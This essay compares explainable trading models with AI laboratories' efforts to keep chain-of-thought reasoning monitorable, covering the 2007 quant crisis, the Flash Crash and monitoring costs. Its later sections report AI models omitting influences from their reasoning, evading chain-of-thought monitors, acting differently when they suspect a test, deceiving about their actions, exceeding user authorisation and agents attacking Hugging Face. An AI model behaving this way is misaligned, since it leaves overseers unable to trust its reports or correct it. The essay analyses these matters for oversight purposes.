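| Use own forecasts | 24.5 |

The difference between the top two rows could easily be luck. People also chose their own method in this round, so some rows may have attracted better forecasters. The first round used random assignment, so its results are stronger evidence that unlimited adjustment does harm.

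### When an override pays

Dietvorst and colleagues point out that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people know something important that the model doesn't. Suppose a company gives its shareholders a separate business worth 30% of its value. Its share price falls by about 30%, but the shareholders have lost nothing. A model that uses raw prices may treat this as a crash and place an order, which a trader who has read the news can block. The trader needs to know that the model uses raw prices, but not how it combines them with its other inputs, so the override would work nearly as well on a neural network as on a simple model.

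Whether a trader should override a model depends on how the losses avoided compare with the profits lost to false alarms. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts, 20 of them from faulty data. The trader blocks 12 of the faulty forecasts, but also 98 good ones that would have earned an average of $2,000 each, so the false alarms cost $196,000. If each faulty forecast would have lost $50,000, the trader saves $600,000 and the fund is $404,000 better off. If each would have lost only $10,000, the trader saves $120,000 and the fund is $76,000 worse off.

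Understanding the model improves this result only if it helps the trader catch more faults or raise fewer false alarms. Seeing the coefficients did neither in the experiments with flats. On typical flats, people followed the readable two-input model no more closely than the opaque eight-input one, and they would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions. None of these experiments measured a fund's returns, and professionals with better information might get better results. By the same arithmetic, though, they would still gain more from stopping rare, expensive faults than from making frequent small corrections.

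### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares with quantitative models made unprecedented losses. They bought shares that scored well on their signals and shorted those that scored badly. David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day would not be expected in the history of the universe, so the curve described the risk very poorly.

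Many of these strategies were relatively easy to understand. In *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated portfolios based on five valuation factors. One was book-to-market, the ratio of a company's value in its accounts to its stock-market value. A manager could say exactly why a fund owned a share that scored well on this ratio.

The leading explanation is that many funds held similar portfolios and had to shrink them at the same time. Suppose a fund with $1 million of capital borrows enough to hold $4 million of shares long and $4 million short. If the shares it owns fall by 1% and the shares it has shorted rise by 1%, it loses $80,000, or 8% of its capital. To return to the same ratio of positions to capital, it has to cut its positions by $640,000. It does this by selling shares that have just fallen and buying back shares that have just risen, which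 moves prices further in the same direction. Every other fund with the same portfolio then loses money and has to cut its positions too.

Khandani and Lo's simulations suggest that this began in July and continued until the end of the year. They identify a brief sell-off on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. In their simulations, a simple market-making strategy, which makes money by trading with people who want to buy or sell quickly, lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after. They take this as a sign that funds throughout the market were cutting their positions and that firms which usually absorb such sales had withdrawn from 8 August. They infer all this from prices and trades, and in an earlier version of the paper they call their account a set of conjectures.

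If the account is right, a manager could have understood every line of the fund's model and still not known what to do. The manager could have learned from the model why the fund owned a share, but not how many other funds owned it or how much those funds had borrowed. A manager who blamed the signals and closed the positions would have helped push prices down and missed any recovery. A manager who kept them needed enough capital to survive until the selling stopped. Borrowing less beforehand would have helped in either case, and didn't require understanding the model.

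A manager who knows that a model relies on popular ratios can at least suspect that competitors hold the same shares. But a fund with an opaque model can also check whether its positions line up with those ratios. The episode also doesn't show whether opaque models would have done better or worse, because it includes no comparison with them.

### When other firms' algorithms react

The problem is worse when trading is faster. Min and Borch analysed it using their interviews and fieldwork and the ideas of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. He described these systems as tightly coupled, meaning that one part's output feeds directly into the next, leaving little time to intervene. He also said they have complex interactions, meaning that their parts affect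 one another in ways that nobody planned and that people can't see or immediately understand.

Min and Borch find that trading algorithms respond to one another's orders, often across several exchanges. Knowing how one algorithm works therefore isn't enough to predict what will happen when thousands of others react to it.

Their main example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US markets lost $1 trillion in less than half an hour. According to the official investigation, a mutual fund's algorithm was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, on a share index. Other algorithms took the selling as a sign that prices would fall further and sold too. More than 15,000 traders were trading that contract, using many different strategies. The price of some shares fell to a penny.

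Some firms' safety checks may have made things worse. Many firms compare fast data that they buy directly from exchanges with a slower official feed, and stop trading if the two don't match. That day, the New York Stock Exchange's public data ran more than 20 seconds late for several shares. The mismatch led many algorithms to stop trading, which left fewer buyers when they were needed. The official report said these pauses weren't a dominant cause, but later researchers have disputed this.

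A developer who knew such an algorithm perfectly could have predicted that it would stop when the data disagreed, but would have found it much harder to foresee that so many other algorithms would stop at the same time. Orders to sell automatically after a loss cause a similar problem. They stay hidden until the price reaches a set level, so a firm can't see how many other firms' orders its own sale might trigger.

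Min and Borch conclude that careful firms can prevent some accidents, but that their precautions can also destabilise the market if many firms take them at once. This limits how much a firm can achieve by understanding its own model, whether the model is readable or opaque.

### Before, during and after a trade

An incident at Tyler Capital shows how long people can take to intervene. In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both transatlantic cables connecting the London firm to its trading system in Illinois. The system could keep trading, but staff could no longer monitor its orders closely. The response took almost 30 minutes. After an automatic alert, the head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool from the exchange, decided it wasn't good enough, and used the kill switch, which cancels all outstanding orders.

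The system wasn't malfunctioning, and Min and Borch think most firms would react much faster to a dangerous fault. But even a response within a minute would be slow for algorithms that trade in millionths of a second. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Tyler's head of trading stopped the machine-learning model because staff couldn't see clearly enough what it was doing, so the decision didn't depend on understanding the model.

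In fast trading, people therefore have to use their understanding of a model before it trades. A builder who can see that a model depends too heavily on one input can change the model, set a limit for it, or decide what should trigger the kill switch. Firms can also prepare by rehearsing failures. In 2018, Tyler hired a law firm to help simulate a disaster in which its strategies interacted badly while its monitoring was broken. Staff had to relax some of the system's controls to make the disaster possible. The law firm judged the normal protections extremely strong, but Tyler tightened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards.

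A readable model also helps after a failure, because staff can examine it without time pressure and repair the part that went wrong. The evidence for this comes from model builders' experience, not from experiments that measured whether the repaired models made more money.

For strategies that trade once a day or once a month, people have time to inspect an unusual order before sending it. They can check the data and the news, and a model with few inputs gives them less to check. But the experiments don't support relying on a model's readability to second-guess its individual forecasts. The participants weren't professional traders, and Dietvorst and colleagues say research on professional forecasters would be especially informative. A trading firm could test directly whether readability helps its portfolio managers intervene by giving them readable and opaque versions of the same strategy,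 planting faults in both, and comparing the managers' profits with those of the same models left alone.

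## Whether AI laboratories face the same choice

Laboratories that build the most capable AI systems also have to decide how well they need to understand a model before they use it. Unlike a trading firm, they can't fall back on a simple model such as a regression on three signals, because a model that simple can't write software. Their options are all opaque neural networks, but some of these write out more of their reasoning than others, and laboratories can influence how much.

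The nearest counterpart to an explainable trading model is a model with a readable chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Each piece of this text becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose someone asks a model to cut a company's computing bill. The model might write that an old database costs the most, and that it will delete the database even though it can't tell whether anyone still uses it. A person or, more often, a second AI model monitoring the text could step in before the deletion.

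OpenAI calls the ease of spotting such things "monitorability". In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

A chain of thought falls between an interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation. The model writes it before the answer and uses it to reach that answer, but it can omit things that affected the result. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from 2025, and later research found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, so the figures probably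 understate how much the text reveals.

Even an incomplete record of a model's reasoning is useful after a failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, said the work would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Readable trading models also seem to help most when people have time to examine what went wrong.

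### What readable reasoning costs

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied the trade-off between accuracy and legibility at OpenAI using grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became accurate but hard to follow. It solved each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than those the model wrote before this training.

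The researchers then trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The larger model earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. In a second role, it earned rewards for convincing wrong solutions, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from.

After several rounds, solutions from the correct-solution role were substantially more accurate than the original model's and just as easy for contractors to judge. But they were still less accurate than those from the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

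The result depended on the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used to train it. Training worked when the verifier was about a thousandth the size of the larger model. When the verifier was ten times smaller than that, training became unstable. When it was as large as the model, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers say that poor settings may explain the two failures, so the size of the tax isn't fixed even in this experiment.

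The tradeoff in Kirchner and colleagues' study also involves something slightly different from monitorability, because they measured whether people could check a solution. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Someone overseeing an AI agent needs to know what the agent is trying to do, and a correct and tidy solution may not show that.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It advised against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write such reasoning even when it doesn't reflect what the model is actually doing. Kirchner and colleagues suggest keeping both benefits by letting the model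 reason separately from the solution it submits for checking.

The guideline describes what OpenAI thinks laboratories should do, but OpenAI has not always followed it. Graders accidentally saw the chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

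Laboratories can also use more computing power to make a model's reasoning easier to read. For example, they could use a smaller model that has to write out more steps to get the same result. Researchers call the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

Choosing a more explainable model could require much more computing power if it means giving up a more efficient design. In an ordinary language model, each piece of text passes once through the network's layers before the model writes the next piece. With a technique called recurrent depth, a block of layers processes its own output several times first, so the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. On those figures, a laboratory that refused the technique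 would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance.

OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's researchers say they limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. If so, OpenAI gave up some efficiency for legibility, but probably much less than the studies' figures suggest, because it still used the technique to some extent.

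Reading a model's reasoning also costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks.

OpenAI's monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, then sends worrying cases to AI investigators that examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The expense of this system doesn't come from using a readable model. OpenAI would need much of the system even for a model that wrote down none of its reasoning, and might need to spend more on other checks to replace the missing text.

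AI laboratories, like traders, can lose time by trying to keep their models legible. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release while it tightened security and extended its monitoring. Only part of that delay was for legibility.

These drawbacks may shrink. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so the model isn't trained to please the monitor. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, but researchers had deliberately made those models less monitorable, so the method is still unproven on the largest systems.

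### What OpenAI has chosen so far

OpenAI recently released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor.

OpenAI argues in its defence that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI regards good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, and it monitors all of Astra's use of tools outside the company.

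If misbehaviour has become harder to spot, counting flags will make the newer model look better behaved than it is. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better behaved, and it found the loss of monitorability largely in tests where the model was told to avoid detection. Still, a company that can see less of what a model is doing should be less sure that it is behaving well.

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what testers saw it do. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive about what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised. The UK hedge fund's managers, by contrast, refused to trade on their best model because they couldn't see why it worked.

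The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was again harder to monitor in some ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI released this model too. Mowshowitz thinks the company has no plan to fix the problem, though he accepts that monitors can still catch particular kinds of sabotage when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions.

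His criticism is too strong if it means that nobody at OpenAI is working on the problem. The company checks monitorability during training and before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A week before GPT-6.2's system card, it also published a study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The study used two rough indicators. One was how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, since a model that can solve a problem this way has less need to show its steps. The other was how well the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought.

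More capable underlying models and some design changes raised the first indicator, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise the second. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If that is right, a laboratory that insists on keeping its models as legible as they are today will have to give up more capability, or fund more research, with each new generation.

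Giving a monitor more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help, however. Exame reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored simulated records of GPT-6 Astra's work for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. The system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. In other tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone didn't reveal. Similarly, in the experiments with prices of flats, people who could see a model's coefficients corrected its worst mistakes less than people who couldn't.

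*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. One condition is that reading a model's reasoning improves monitoring beyond watching its actions alone. In the UK test, reading the reasoning made monitoring worse, so sacrificing anything to keep it readable would have had no benefit there.

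OpenAI made all these release decisions, and other laboratories may choose differently. But none of the decisions was to withhold a capable model because people couldn't follow its reasoning. OpenAI has made smaller sacrifices for legibility while designing and training its models.

### How soon errors show, and what they can cost

A fast trading firm can often tell within weeks whether a model works, because every mistake affects its profit. Laboratories also see some mistakes quickly, such as a program that doesn't run, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying in its monitoring. But a model can complete a task and still do something it wasn't allowed to do. If it gives a misleading report of its work, the user may never find out. The most serious failures are also rare, so laboratories face the difficulty BlackRock had with models of market panics.

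Traders can also cap a loss more easily than laboratories can, by limiting how much money they put into an opaque strategy. Laboratories try to contain their models with isolated computers and limits on access, and OpenAI now thinks it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also says the Hugging Face attack showed that isolation alone isn't enough.

Even perfect isolation would protect people only during training. Customers want models that can use their files, software and internet connections, and each of these gives the model another way to do damage. Much of that damage would fall on people outside the laboratory. Opaque trading can hurt outsiders too, as the Flash Crash did, but the fund normally loses its own money first.

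### Who can refuse, and what rivals do

Senior managers at the UK hedge fund could overrule the people who built its best model, and clients can take their money out of a fund they no longer trust. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These people don't have to be the model's builders, but they belong to the same organisation and share some of its interests.

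Outside testers have less power. The UK institute can publish what it finds, but OpenAI decides whether to release the model. For a time, OpenAI also asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. They will know more than ordinary outside testers, but the right to observe doesn't give them the power to refuse a model.

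Customers could in principle also refuse models that are hard to understand. JP Morgan chose simpler models partly because it could explain them more easily to clients. But many of the AI laboratories' business customers complain about the cost of using the most advanced models. Recurrent depth lowers that cost by hiding part of the reasoning, so their complaints give laboratories a reason to make models less legible.

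Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. A laboratory that needed twice the computing power to keep its model's reasoning readable would struggle to compete on price.

Trading firms compete hard too, but a fund that turns down an opaque model can still make money from its other strategies. A laboratory whose main model falls behind may lose customers for most of what it sells. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related point about recurrent depth, telling Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might". Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

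OpenAI has since proposed one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want laboratories to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. They suggest that the test for the first level focus on monitorability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argue that common rules would stop careful companies from losing out to careless ones, and say that OpenAI's pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage.

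This would be much closer to the hedge fund's rule than anything laboratories do now, because a model could fail for being too hard to follow. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce it. It would also measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and Pachocki accepts that laboratories' figures for this are hard to compare. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

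### How far the comparison with trading holds

The comparison with trading is most useful for predicting who will insist on models they can understand. In trading, the people who insisted were mainly managers and clients who would have to answer for a loss or pay for it. Firms that traded their own money and got quick results were more willing to use opaque models, and relied on tests, limits and monitoring. OpenAI has behaved more like those firms, releasing a model that was harder to monitor and adding other protections. Someone who had studied only trading firms could have guessed this, knowing that few people outside OpenAI can refuse a release and that its customers want cheaper models.

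A good record can mislead AI laboratories as well as traders. A strategy that sells insurance against a crash looks excellent until the crash comes, and a model that has caused no serious harm in several months of use may be in the same position. Seeing how the strategy or model works could reveal a danger that hasn't yet shown up in the results.

The comparison is weakest on what people give up when they ask for a model they can understand. An investor timing the US market could replace 12,000 parameters with one line of arithmetic and lose very little, but nobody has a one-line substitute for a model that writes software. The evidence that simple trading models often earn nearly as much as complex ones is therefore almost no guide to how much performance a laboratory would lose.

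A laboratory also learns less from tests than a trading firm does. A network that forecasts prices handles a backtest in the same way as live data, but a language model may recognise that someone is testing it. Exame reports that six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI examined from real use of its coding tool. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, good results don't show how it will behave in real use, however many times the laboratory runs the same test. The laboratory therefore has a stronger reason than a trading firm to want to read the model's reasoning, which is also where these suspicions appeared.
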